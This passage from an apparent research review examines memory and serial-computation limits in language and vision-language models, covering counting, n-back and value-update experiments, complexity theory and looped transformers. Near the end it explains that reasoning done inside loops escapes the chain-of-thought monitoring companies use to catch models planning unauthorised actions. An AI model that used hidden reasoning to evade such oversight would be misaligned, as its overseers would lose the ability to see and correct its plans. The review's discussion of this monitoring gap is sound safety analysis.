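Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, gave language models a fading memory for the whole of training. They trained each model with and without fading, using the same random starting point and order of examples. When fading began with the most recent token, the models did worse and made spelling mistakes because they lost track of the beginnings of words. The models did better when the last five to ten tokens stayed perfectly clear and only older ones faded.

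With ten clear tokens, grammar scores rose by 1.0 percentage point after training on 10 million words and by 2.3 points after training on 100 million. The improvement in next-token prediction was consistent but small, equivalent to raising the probability of the right token by about 1 to 2 percent. Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to shrink when models train on billions of words, because the models can then learn that nearby words usually matter most. This expectation fits the bus example, but in their experiments the benefit grew with the amount of data.

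Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared several kinds of memory limit in models of two sizes, trained on up to 2 billion tokens. They tested growing memories on the two smaller collections of text. The distance penalty that Mita and colleagues had used did not improve grammar, but a "forgetting gate" did. The gate gives each word a learned value between 0 and 1, and the weight of an earlier word is multiplied by the values of all the words since. If three words follow it with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, its weight falls to about 40 percent. A model whose forgetting gate started strong and gradually weakened did better on grammar than any model with a fixed limit.

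These limits did not help the models predict which words people read slowly, although they should have if they made the models more like people. Thamma and Heilbron's fading memory made the predictions worse, and none of the limits that Bu and colleagues tried made them significantly better than an ordinary transformer's.

These experiments give modest support to the claim that a restricted memory can help a learner with little data, but much less to the claim that this benefit explains why adults can hold only four items. The largest gains came from models whose limits faded away by the end of training. The limits also affected how far back a model's memory reached, rather than how many items it could keep distinct. And a machine with a large memory can restrict it while learning and remove the restriction afterwards, getting the benefit without giving up the capacity.

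### Limited time, computation and communication

Limits may have shaped human intelligence even if they did not improve it. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that many familiar features of human thought are solutions to three problems: people have little time to learn, fixed computing power, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

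People have to learn from limited data because they live for fewer than a million hours. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have been killed before seeing that many. People therefore need strong expectations about the world before they see much of it. Engineers can often collect more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which would take over 5,000 years to say aloud at normal speaking speed. But machines also have little data for some problems, such as adapting to a new user, and Griffiths expects them to need more human-like ways of learning for these.

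Griffiths attributes people's habit of breaking problems into parts to their limited computation. Any scrambled Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that a machine has to store them in a huge table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They complete one part of the cube at a time, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences that fit in a booklet.

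Griffiths concludes that subgoals are not a necessary part of intelligence, because a system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end. But for many problems, no realistic amount would be enough. A task with ten options at each of twelve steps has a trillion possible plans, while dividing it into three parts of four steps leaves only 30,000 to check. A machine a million times faster than a person could search just six steps further without subgoals, so it would still benefit from them on long problems. Its subgoals might be larger than a person's, or different, but breaking up a problem is probably useful to any mind with finite computing power.

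The argument about communication is stronger. People teach, write and divide their work because they cannot transfer experience directly from one brain to another. A machine that could pass what it had learned directly to another machine would have less need to do these things, and Griffiths expects that such machines might lack these parts of human intelligence.

Current language models are a poor test of that prediction because they learned mainly from human writing, and so picked up human ways of explaining and dividing problems whether or not they need them. Systems that learned the board game Go largely by playing against themselves are a better test. Go experts have found some of these systems' moves alien, because the moves were the ones most likely to bring a small advantage many turns later and served no goal a person could identify.

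## Vision and language models that lose track of items

Some artificial neural networks also fail when they have to handle more than a few items at once, and skull size and food supply can't explain these failures. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, mix up and miscount objects. Language models confuse items from earlier in a text even though they still have access to all of it.

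### Scenes with more than a few objects

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on pictures of simple coloured shapes. The models were very accurate with up to five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply with six or more. People have a similar limit when they have no time to count one by one. Image generators failed at about the same point when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods.

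Accuracy also depended on how the target differed from the other objects. In another test, the models had to say whether a picture contained a particular target among up to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model was right every time. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, the models were right about 90 percent of the time with five objects and much less often with more. Colour alone identifies the green circle, but a model has to combine colour and shape to find the green L, because every other object shares one of those features with it.

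Shared features also caused mistakes when the models described a scene. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. Campbell and colleagues counted such sets of three in each scene, and the models made more errors in scenes with more of them.

Some failures that looked like poor reasoning may have had the same cause. In an analogy test, the models were given a pair of objects and had to find the other pair whose objects matched each other in the same ways. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, scored 91 percent when all the pairs were in one picture and 99 percent when each pair had its own picture.

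The counting results are harder to interpret. The models counted best when every object had a different colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to identical objects having the most codes in common. But a picture of ten red circles has no colours or shapes to swap, so the models must have confused the circles' locations or lost count. They made these errors even though they were told to describe each object before giving the total.

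### Evidence for reusable codes

These were mostly commercial models, and Campbell and colleagues could only infer from the models' mistakes that they used shared codes. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers showed it one letter at a time, using sixteen combinations of four colours and four shapes, and compared its activity for each. If the model has reusable codes for colour and shape, its activity for a red T should be more like its activity for a red L than for a blue L. If it has a separate code for each combination, its activity for the red T should be equally unlike both. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first prediction and 0.63 with the second.

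The two predictions partly agree, because under both of them each combination is most similar to itself. If sharing one feature makes two codes half alike, the predictions have a correlation of 0.63 with each other. A system with perfectly reusable codes would then also produce the figure of 0.63, so that figure does not mean that the model also has separate codes. Two other models also fitted the first prediction better than the second, though less closely, with correlations of 0.83 against 0.56 and 0.62 against 0.46.

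The researchers then gave Qwen pictures of 50 objects. One was the target, and about a third of the rest shared its colour, a third its shape and a third neither. The model's attention went mainly to the objects that shared a feature with the target. Shared codes would have this effect, because an object that activates half of the target's code partly matches the target.

### Pointing to one object at a time

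People avoid such confusions by attending to objects one at a time. Molmo, another open model, does something similar because its developers trained it to point. It writes each object's coordinates before giving a count.

Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo's attention concentrates on each object as it writes that object's coordinates, although nobody trained the attention directly. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with that of a later object in the list, the model skipped ahead and continued from there. When they sent its attention back to an object it had already listed, the model did not start again from there. The model therefore keeps some record of how far it has got.

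To test whether pointing prevents errors, the researchers trained one version of Qwen to answer directly and another to point to each object and describe it before answering. Both versions learned to find a single target among 50 objects with almost perfect accuracy. When the researchers added more targets, which should have made the task easier, the direct version failed but the pointing version still succeeded. The researchers also trained both versions to count up to ten objects. With 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero, while the pointing version still counted well.

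Writing more text was not enough to produce this benefit. The model did worse when the researchers replaced the coordinates with dots, and when it described each object before giving its coordinates. Selecting a place first and then reading off the features there seems to help, and people are thought to search a crowded scene in the same way.

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors without giving up reusable codes. Their evidence comes mainly from artificial pictures. On photographs, the pointing version did better with larger numbers, but both versions did poorly even with the numbers used in training. The method also needed special training for each task, and the original Qwen counted very badly when the researchers only asked it to point. Webb and Cohen, who helped develop the theory that shared codes limit working memory, co-wrote the paper, so it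 is not an independent test of that theory.

### Failing to name a number

The direct version may have scored zero for another reason. During its training, the right answer was never 11 or more, so it may not have learned to give such answers for pictures.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a small model to study this problem. They taught it to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones on a Go board only up to 49. It then counted characters perfectly up to 99 but miscounted the stones on boards with 50 or more, although it had learned all the number words it needed.

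A simple classifier could read from the model's internal activity which points on the board held a black stone, even when there were 120. The model had therefore kept track of the individual stones, but this does not show that it had computed their total, because the researchers added them up themselves. A comparison task is better evidence that it computed a total. When the model was given a board with 50 to 99 stones and a row of characters, its answers about whether there were as many characters as stones were right more than 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

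Pang and colleagues found a similar failure in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, on boards with up to 20 stones. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, and that models need a single internal scale for numbers in pictures and text. If they are right, this limit comes from how engineers build and train the models and is not a necessary result of shared codes. Counting tests alone therefore can't measure interference. The search and description tests are better because they don't require the model to name a large number.

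### Comparing letters several steps apart

The n-back task, in which people compare each letter in a sequence with the one a set number of steps earlier, can also test language models. People get worse as the number of steps increases, possibly because they have to hold more letters in mind. A language model doesn't have to hold any, because the whole sequence stays in its context window.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the task to 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Gong measured each model's sensitivity, which is how far apart its responses to matches and non-matches are, divided by the spread of those responses. A model with zero sensitivity can't tell matches from non-matches.

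| Steps back | Median sensitivity | Accuracy of a model that favours neither answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 68% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 60% |

Even the largest model's score fell from 4.28 to 1.15. Most of the false alarms came from lures, which are letters that match the current one but are at the wrong distance. If the correct distance is two, the last letter in the sequence "r t k r" should be compared with the "t", and the first "r" is a lure. At that distance, the models typically reported a match for 79 percent of the lures one place too near or too far, but for only 4 percent of other non-matches.

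A model might make these errors because its attention is too blurred to pick out the right position, or because other letters interfere with its decision even when its attention is on the right one. To distinguish these explanations, Gong looked at matches that the models missed. The attention that mattered most for the task was on the wrong line in 16 percent of misses at two steps back, 7 percent at three and 8 percent at four. In most misses, then, the models' attention was on the right letter, but they still gave the wrong answer.

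When a model wrongly accepted a lure, it usually attended to a neighbouring line, typically the lure's own. Gong attributes this to a search for any earlier copy of the current letter. The models still had the information needed to reject the lures. At two steps back, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity correctly identified 95 percent of these lures.

Gong then changed the models' activity to see what would improve their performance. Sharpening the most important attention patterns raised sensitivity by a median of about 0.05. Halving the information about which letter stood at each position, except the correct position, raised it by a median of 0.60. With this change, the largest model did better at three steps back (3.38) than it did at two steps back without it (2.42). Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information made almost no difference.

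This is good evidence that competing letters cause many of the errors. But blurring every letter except the right one also gives the model a strong hint about which letter to use, so the gain of 0.60 probably overstates how much a model could improve by suppressing the other letters on its own. Gong presents the blurring as a test of the cause rather than a practical remedy.

### Whether the models were doing the right task

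A model may also do badly because it does an easier task than the one it was given. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested small and medium-sized models on tracking an X that moved around a grid. When they had to compare its position with the one two or three steps earlier, the main models' responses better matched a comparison with the position just before. They also did worse with the grid as an image than as text, although the vision model was better at reading the position of a single X from an image.

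Gong checked for such drift and found that the instructed distance fitted the answers best in 76 of 90 cases. The exceptions all came from small models comparing letters four or more steps apart. Drift therefore explains some failures on this task, but not most of Gong's results. Gong first gave each model three solved sequences, which may have helped it follow the rule.

Gong also trained very small networks on this task alone. Networks with a single attention layer got worse as the distance increased. Adding a second layer and a way to carry information forward between layers removed the decline, and sensitivity stayed above 6 at every distance from one to six. The first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and the second can compare it directly with the current letter.

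Using attention therefore doesn't make the limit unavoidable. This doesn't refute the trade-off, because these small networks could do nothing else and so didn't need reusable codes. A better test would be to train a general language model on the task until the decline disappeared, then check whether the model had become slower to learn related tasks.

The similarity among the 15 models is also weaker evidence for a general trade-off than it looks, because they are all transformers trained to predict text. Gong found the same decline in a state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a running summary instead of accessing it directly. But that compression can lose information about earlier letters, so the decline may have a different cause.

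### Old values that get in the way

Interference also affects the more practical task of finding the latest value in a record. A patient's record might give a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on discharge. To give the latest value, a reader has to ignore the two earlier ones.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models on a longer version with 46 categories, such as "tools" and "landform". The text repeatedly assigned a new word to each category, up to 400 times, and the model then had to give the last word for each. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Most wrong answers were earlier words from the same category, though under heavy interference the models increasingly gave words that had never appeared.

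More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran another test with the length fixed. Every text contained the same number of updates to 46 categories, and only the number of categories the model had to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it had to report two, but less than 5 percent of the time when it had to report all 46. Text length can't explain this difference. The longer answer may explain part of it, since an early mistake could affect what the model writes next, but the errors in the main experiment point to interference from old values.

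The number of parameters in a model had a detectable effect on how well it resisted interference, but the size of its context window did not. A larger context window does not by itself help a model separate the current value from the old ones.

Instructions to forget earlier values barely helped. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a made-up exchange in which the model appeared to answer the question and the user then started a new list. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it had after 30 to 45 without it. The models can therefore set old information aside to some extent.

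Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025. Larger models lost accuracy more slowly, so the best models of late 2026 may handle many more updates, although long context windows alone would not show that they can.

### Newer models on search and counting

Newer models have largely overcome the limit that Campbell and colleagues found in visual search. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Guessing would be right half the time.

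| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering directly | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

The two strongest models seem to have reached the same accuracy in different ways. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens of reasoning for each letter added to a picture that contained the target, much as people take longer to search a more crowded display. Opus typically wrote about five tokens in total. In a harder test, the models searched for a black T among black Ls. When there was no T, GPT-5.5 wrote about 80 tokens of reasoning for four letters and 422 for 32. Opus wrote three or four tokens regardless of the number of letters, and was right every time.

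Opus therefore seems to have done most of the search without writing any steps. This counts against the idea that a flexible system always has to inspect look-alike objects one at a time. Opus might have more precise codes than older models, or it might have learned separate codes for common combinations such as a red T. Wick measured only answers and token counts, which can't distinguish these explanations. Both models also counted Ts almost perfectly, but there were never more than four, a number people can recognize at a glance.

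Models still have difficulty counting larger numbers of real objects. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models at their strongest reasoning settings on 546 photographs with mirrors or glass. Some questions asked how many times an object appeared in the picture, counting reflections, and the correct answer averaged about 11. GPT-6 Astra's answers were off by about 25 percent, while those of five people were off by 0.6 percent. On questions about the number of separate objects, where a cat and its reflection count as one, GPT-6 Astra's error was 38 percent and the people's was 0.8 percent.

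The people could look at one part of the picture, then another, and check their work, so their low error reflects careful counting and not a large capacity. The comparison suggests that the models have not learned to use their reasoning steps as effectively. Increasing the longest side of the image from 512 to 2,048 pixels cut Qwen3.8-27B's error on visible objects from 28 to 19 percent, but doubling it again brought no further improvement.

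*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models count objects in photographs with misleading details, such as six bottles in packaging printed with the number 24. GPT-6 Astra was right on 43 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 on 25 percent. These scores are a poor measure of ordinary counting, because the researchers kept only pictures that three other leading models had all got wrong. Many of the failures also had nothing to do with capacity. A hint such as "Ignore numbers written in the image" raised the two scores to 65 and 38 percent, so the models could often count correctly when the prompt made clear what to count.

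Hints raised accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average for pictures of dense or irregular groups of objects. Most wrong answers on these pictures were ordinary miscounts. These results are the best evidence in the study that frontier models still lose track of items, although poor visual perception could produce the same errors.

### Larger models or more steps

The improvement since 2024 could come from larger models or from more reasoning steps. The leading companies change model size, reasoning steps and training data all at once, so comparing their successive models can't separate the effects. Open models allow cleaner comparisons.

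| Test | Effect of a larger model | Effect of written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading photographs | 14% to 19% correct | 13% to 27% correct |
| Objects visible in mirrors and glass | Error of 22% to 21% | Not compared |
| Latest value in a long text | Clear improvement | No improvement in three of four pairs |

In the first two rows, the larger model is Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters and the smaller one has 4 billion. The reasoning result in the first row comes from a different Qwen model, which answered once with reasoning off and once with reasoning of unlimited length. For counting, a sevenfold increase in size helped less than letting a model reason. For updated values, the larger model did better, but reasoning mostly did not help.

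Reasoning steps probably help only if each one picks out the right item. A model that retrieves an outdated value will write it down and reason from it. The same applies to pictures. According to *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of counting research, vision-language models often match or beat specialised counting systems when prompted to locate the objects first. *GeoScope* (2026), a study of questions about satellite and aerial images, reports that listing, pointing and reasoning do not consistently improve counting without training. Experiments by Haputhanthri and colleagues suggest why the results vary. Their model counted well by pointing only after it was trained to connect each pair of coordinates to an object.

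Frankland and colleagues' theory allows a system to handle more items by using more precise codes or by processing the items one at a time, so better performance from larger models or more steps would not refute the trade-off. Opus's success with 32 letters fits the theory if the model would still fail with 300, and would fail with fewer letters when they looked alike.

A harder test would use newly invented shapes, so that the model could not rely on combinations it had already learned, and would require an answer in a single pass. Researchers would then keep adding look-alike objects. If the model stayed accurate with hundreds of them and also applied what it learned about one shape to similar ones, it would have escaped the trade-off rather than just raised the number of objects at which it fails.

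## Reasoning in one pass or in many steps

A model that points to objects one at a time takes extra steps to keep them apart. Other problems may need many steps because each step depends on the result of the one before. If so, machines will need step-by-step thought to solve those problems, just as humans do.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input gives a language model more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so the lower layers can't use a result computed near the top. The model gets round this by writing a token, which becomes part of the input and is available to the next pass from the first layer on. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to writing down one's working in a hard maths problem.

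### Following five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps. The obvious way to find the final order is to keep a running record.

| Places swapped | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 3 and 5 | D C E B A |

A thousand swaps take a thousand steps this way, and each step has to wait for the one before.

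Two people could share the work. One combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, which moves the cup in place 1 to place 3, the cup in place 2 to place 1 and the cup in place 3 to place 2. Meanwhile, the other combines the last two swaps, which exchange the cups in places 1 and 4 and those in places 3 and 5. Neither person needs to know which cup is where. They then combine the two rearrangements. A, which starts in place 1, goes to place 3 and then to place 5, as in the table.

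Enough helpers can combine 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements after one round, 256 after two and a single one after ten. A million swaps take about 20 rounds. The number of rounds keeps growing as the list gets longer, but very slowly. Combining four items at a time instead of two would only halve the number of rounds. Looking up the answer in one round would require a table of every possible list, and with ten possible swaps, there are 10²⁰ lists of just 20 swaps.

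Some long lists are much easier than the list of swaps, where order matters. To find out whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips, you only need to count the flips and check whether the number is odd or even, because their order doesn't matter.

The two ways of following the cups also need very different amounts of memory. A running record needs only about 7 bits, enough to store which of the 120 possible orders the cups are in, however long the list of swaps is. Pairing a million swaps produces half a million intermediate results in the first round alone. A thinker with a tiny memory can therefore solve the problem given enough time, but solving it quickly takes far more machinery.

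### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study how the time, memory and hardware needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input. They often model parallel hardware as a circuit of simple logic gates, whose depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and the number of gates grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate in these circuits can take any number of inputs, and some gates turn on only when most of their inputs are on, which makes counting easy.

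William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The coin problem is in TC⁰. The cups problem is in a class called NC¹, where circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the number of rounds does when people combine swaps in pairs. It is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so if circuits of a fixed depth could solve it for lists of any length, they could solve every problem in the class, which most theorists think is impossible.

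In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. One step for each item of input is enough to keep track of the cups. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result, transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

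*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves a similar result for circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, because it can write down one gate's output at each step. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy at working out the combined effect of several rearrangements and at squaring a number repeatedly, especially in models with few layers.

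These proofs show that suitable connection strengths exist, but they don't show that training will find them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. If a model used four layers for each round of pairing, 100 layers would allow 25 rounds, enough for 33 million swaps, which is more than most context windows can hold. In a 2025 discussion on the blog Computational Complexity, one contributor conceded that results about growth are hard to relate to real systems, because even a "shallow" network may have hundreds of layers. So fixed depth doesn't necessarily stop a real model from following the cups, but the model would have to learn to combine swaps in pairs.

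*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small transformers, most with four layers. One task was a version of the cups problem with 60 possible answers and lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote a running record were right at every length. When the researchers erased the record before the model answered, its accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without a record could handle only short lists, though adding layers extended the length they could manage. Replacing the record with meaningless filler text didn't help, because filler gives a model more to process in parallel without carrying any result back to the first layer.

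He and colleagues also tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, MATH-500 and the AIME competition. Erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens did as much harm, but shuffling its sentences did none. Once the chain is complete, the final pass only has to find the answer in it, so the order of the sentences doesn't matter. The experiment doesn't prove that these problems need many steps. The models had learned to do their working in writing, and they might fail without it even on a problem that a differently trained model could solve in one pass.

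### The serial scaling hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many important problems require more sequential computation, and that adding parallel hardware is not enough. They give the example of Sudoku, where a player can fill in many blanks independently if the puzzle is easy, but each blank depends on others if it is hard. Even when both puzzles take the same total work, extra helpers speed up only the easy one.

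They call a problem inherently serial if an ordinary computer can solve it in polynomial time but no circuit of polynomial size can do so with depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. By this standard, even the cups problem counts as parallel, because pairing takes so few rounds.

Their simplest serial example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. Eight rules determine each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A cell's colour five steps later depends on 11 cells of the starting row, so a table with 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries would let a system skip five steps. Skipping ten takes about 2 million entries, and skipping twenty takes about 2 trillion. If each of a model's 100 layers could skip ten steps, one pass would cover 1,000 steps.

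Depth is a much tighter limit for Rule 110 than for the cups. An extra round of pairing doubles the number of swaps a system can follow, but an extra layer adds only a fixed number of steps of Rule 110. Nobody knows a method that avoids this limit for every starting row.

The same difficulty arises in physics. Colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation, so predicting where they will end up can be as serial as running a computer program. Liu and colleagues extend the hypothesis to mathematical questions and to decisions that depend on earlier decisions. They also prove that diffusion models, which generate pictures by refining them over many steps, cannot solve inherently serial problems if the refining network is in TC⁰. A process can therefore take many steps and still be unable to do serial computation.

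But a problem that takes many steps in general can still have shortcuts in most of the cases people meet. An approximate answer may also be enough, as when a chess player judges a position by its general features instead of following every line of play to the end. How much step-by-step reasoning a machine needs therefore depends on which cases it faces and how exact its answers have to be, as well as on whether the problem is serial in general.

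### What remains unproved

Some of these claims are theorems, while others depend on conjectures.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| One pass cannot follow the cups through lists of any length if the model's numbers have a fixed precision | Proved |
| One pass cannot do so even if precision grows slowly with the length of the list | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, unproved |
| No circuit of polynomial size can skip most of the steps of Rule 110 for every starting row | TC ≠ P, unproved |
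| With enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem in P | Proved |
| Many problems that matter in practice are inherently serial | TC ≠ P, and evidence about those problems |

TC is the class of problems that Liu and colleagues count as parallel. The first claim follows from Li and colleagues' finding that a fixed-precision transformer is even weaker than TC⁰. Theorists proved in the 1980s that circuits of that weaker kind can't solve the coin problem for series of arbitrary length.

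Neither conjecture appears to have been settled by early December 2026, although AI has solved many open problems in the field. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that P ≠ NP, the field's most famous conjecture, was missing from the 372 results OpenAI released in October. Anthropic later published a proof by Claude of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof passed automated checks, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, but it does not settle either conjecture about serial problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a proof that checking a list for duplicates takes slightly more gates than a fixed multiple of the list's length. Proving TC ≠ P would require a far stronger result, that some problem in P needs more gates than any polynomial allows when the depth is small.

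Expert belief has also been an unreliable guide. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that some problems require trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Another 2026 result, which Aaronson welcomed in *Bipartite Matching Is in NC*, gave a fast parallel method for matching two groups, such as workers and jobs, without random choices. A problem can seem to require many steps in sequence only because nobody has found a parallel method yet.

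### What models can do without writing

Experiments that forbid written reasoning show how much a real model can do in a single pass. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o made-up facts and tested them on questions that required combining two facts. Because the made-up facts were new, the models could not have memorised the answers. They failed to combine two made-up facts but could succeed when one was real. One possible explanation is that a model looks up particular facts in particular layers. If it finds the first fact only after the layer that could have supplied the second, it can't return to that layer in the same pass.

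Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested models on real facts. One question was which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Both models were released in 2025, Gemini about six months later. But progress was uneven. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Each extra fact also made the task much harder for the models, even though a person with an encyclopedia would find the third fact no harder than the second.

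These percentages depend on the questions, so they can't be turned into a general rate of growth. For mathematics, Redwood Research used a measure meant to make such rates comparable. The measure is how long a typical AIME participant would need for problems that a model gets right half the time without writing out any reasoning. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so if it underestimates how long hard problems take people, the measured growth will be too slow.

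Models can get better at what they do in a single pass without adding layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that the depth of computation in the company's leading models was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a model from 2023. If depth has changed similarly little in other companies' models, much of the improvement must have come from storing facts and methods where a single pass can use them.

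### Looping instead of writing

Engineers can also add steps without adding text. A looped transformer sends its internal activity through some of its layers more than once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a four-layer model that goes through its second and third layers three times, for a depth of eight.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes two models that work this way. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192 layers. Looping saves memory because the model stores fewer connection strengths, but a repeated layer takes about as much computation as a new one, and looping adds no new knowledge. Nanbeige's developers found that running the layers a third time brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

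Another design, Mixture-of-Recursions, varies the number of repetitions from token to token. Its smallest version did worse than an ordinary transformer, but larger versions matched ordinary transformers and often beat them with the same amount of training computation.

Looping can also help a model that has already finished training. In *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, Jason Titus (2026) added a loop through the middle 16 layers of Qwen4-35B. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 48 to 67 percent. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose by 3.3 percentage points, and it wrote 13.9 percent fewer tokens. AIME has 30 problems, so the gain is only one more right answer, but the shorter output suggests that the loop replaced some of the reasoning the model had been writing out.

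Some small models do all their reasoning internally. BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters from the company Pathway, solved 29.5 percent of 400 puzzles that required it to infer a rule from coloured grids, at $0.0007 each. Piacente (2026) reports in *Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos* that it did well on fairly simple visual changes but that its performance was uneven. Sapient Intelligence (2026) reports that its HRM-Text, a model with a billion parameters that runs two stacks of layers in nested loops, scores 56 percent on a test of competition maths. Both models are cheap to run, but much larger models that also write out their reasoning are far better at maths. Titus's looped Qwen, for example, solved 90 percent of the 2025 AIME problems.

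The news site The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though Raschka thinks it highly likely. The report alarmed AI safety researchers because companies read chains of thought to catch models that plan unauthorised actions, and people can't read reasoning that happens in a loop (Fortune, 2026). Judging by Pachocki's figure, Astra still has to write out most of a long argument. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, measured by the longest path of computation that doesn't pass through readable text.

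A model might be able to loop, instead of writing out steps, until it has solved the whole problem, but each repetition uses computation that could have produced more tokens, and training is harder. An ordinary transformer can learn from every token of a text in parallel because the whole text is already there. If each token required the internal result from the previous one, the model would have to work through the text in order. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes such training as close to the worst case for current hardware.

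*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a model of this kind. With 24 recurrent layers, it would pass a text of 1,000 tokens through 24,000 layers in sequence. Zhang has not yet shown that this improves reasoning.

Merrill and Sabharwal call the underlying conflict the parallelism trade-off. A model whose work can all be done quickly in parallel can't solve a problem that has no fast parallel solution, whatever the model's design. Chain of thought avoids much of this conflict in training, because a model can learn in parallel from finished texts that include intermediate steps, then generate its own steps one token at a time.

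### Serial thought in people and machines

The regions of the human brain send signals back and forth, so a person can make more than one pass over a problem and think for minutes without writing anything. But most people cannot hold the places of five cups in mind at once, so a person with a long list of swaps would probably work on paper, a few symbols at a time, much as a model does when it writes a chain of thought.

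The machine can change this narrow channel in ways that a person can't. It can lengthen the channel by keeping hundreds of thousands of tokens of earlier working within reach, run each step faster, and make each step carry more. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas a loop passes on thousands of numbers. Even if only one bit of each number were usable, 4,000 numbers would carry about 240 times as much as a token.

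Wider steps have drawbacks too. Writing a token removes small errors because the token must come from a fixed list. Without this correction, errors might build up over many loops. Yang's contrast between estimating a sum by feel and calculating it with symbols suggests the same risk. Human writing also gives a model many examples of working through a problem in words, but none of doing it in internal numbers.

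If TC ≠ P, some problems take many steps in sequence on any machine of practical size. A machine can use tables to skip steps, as with Rule 110, but the tables soon become impossibly large. Serial reasoning would then reflect a general trade-off between time and hardware rather than an accident of the brain.

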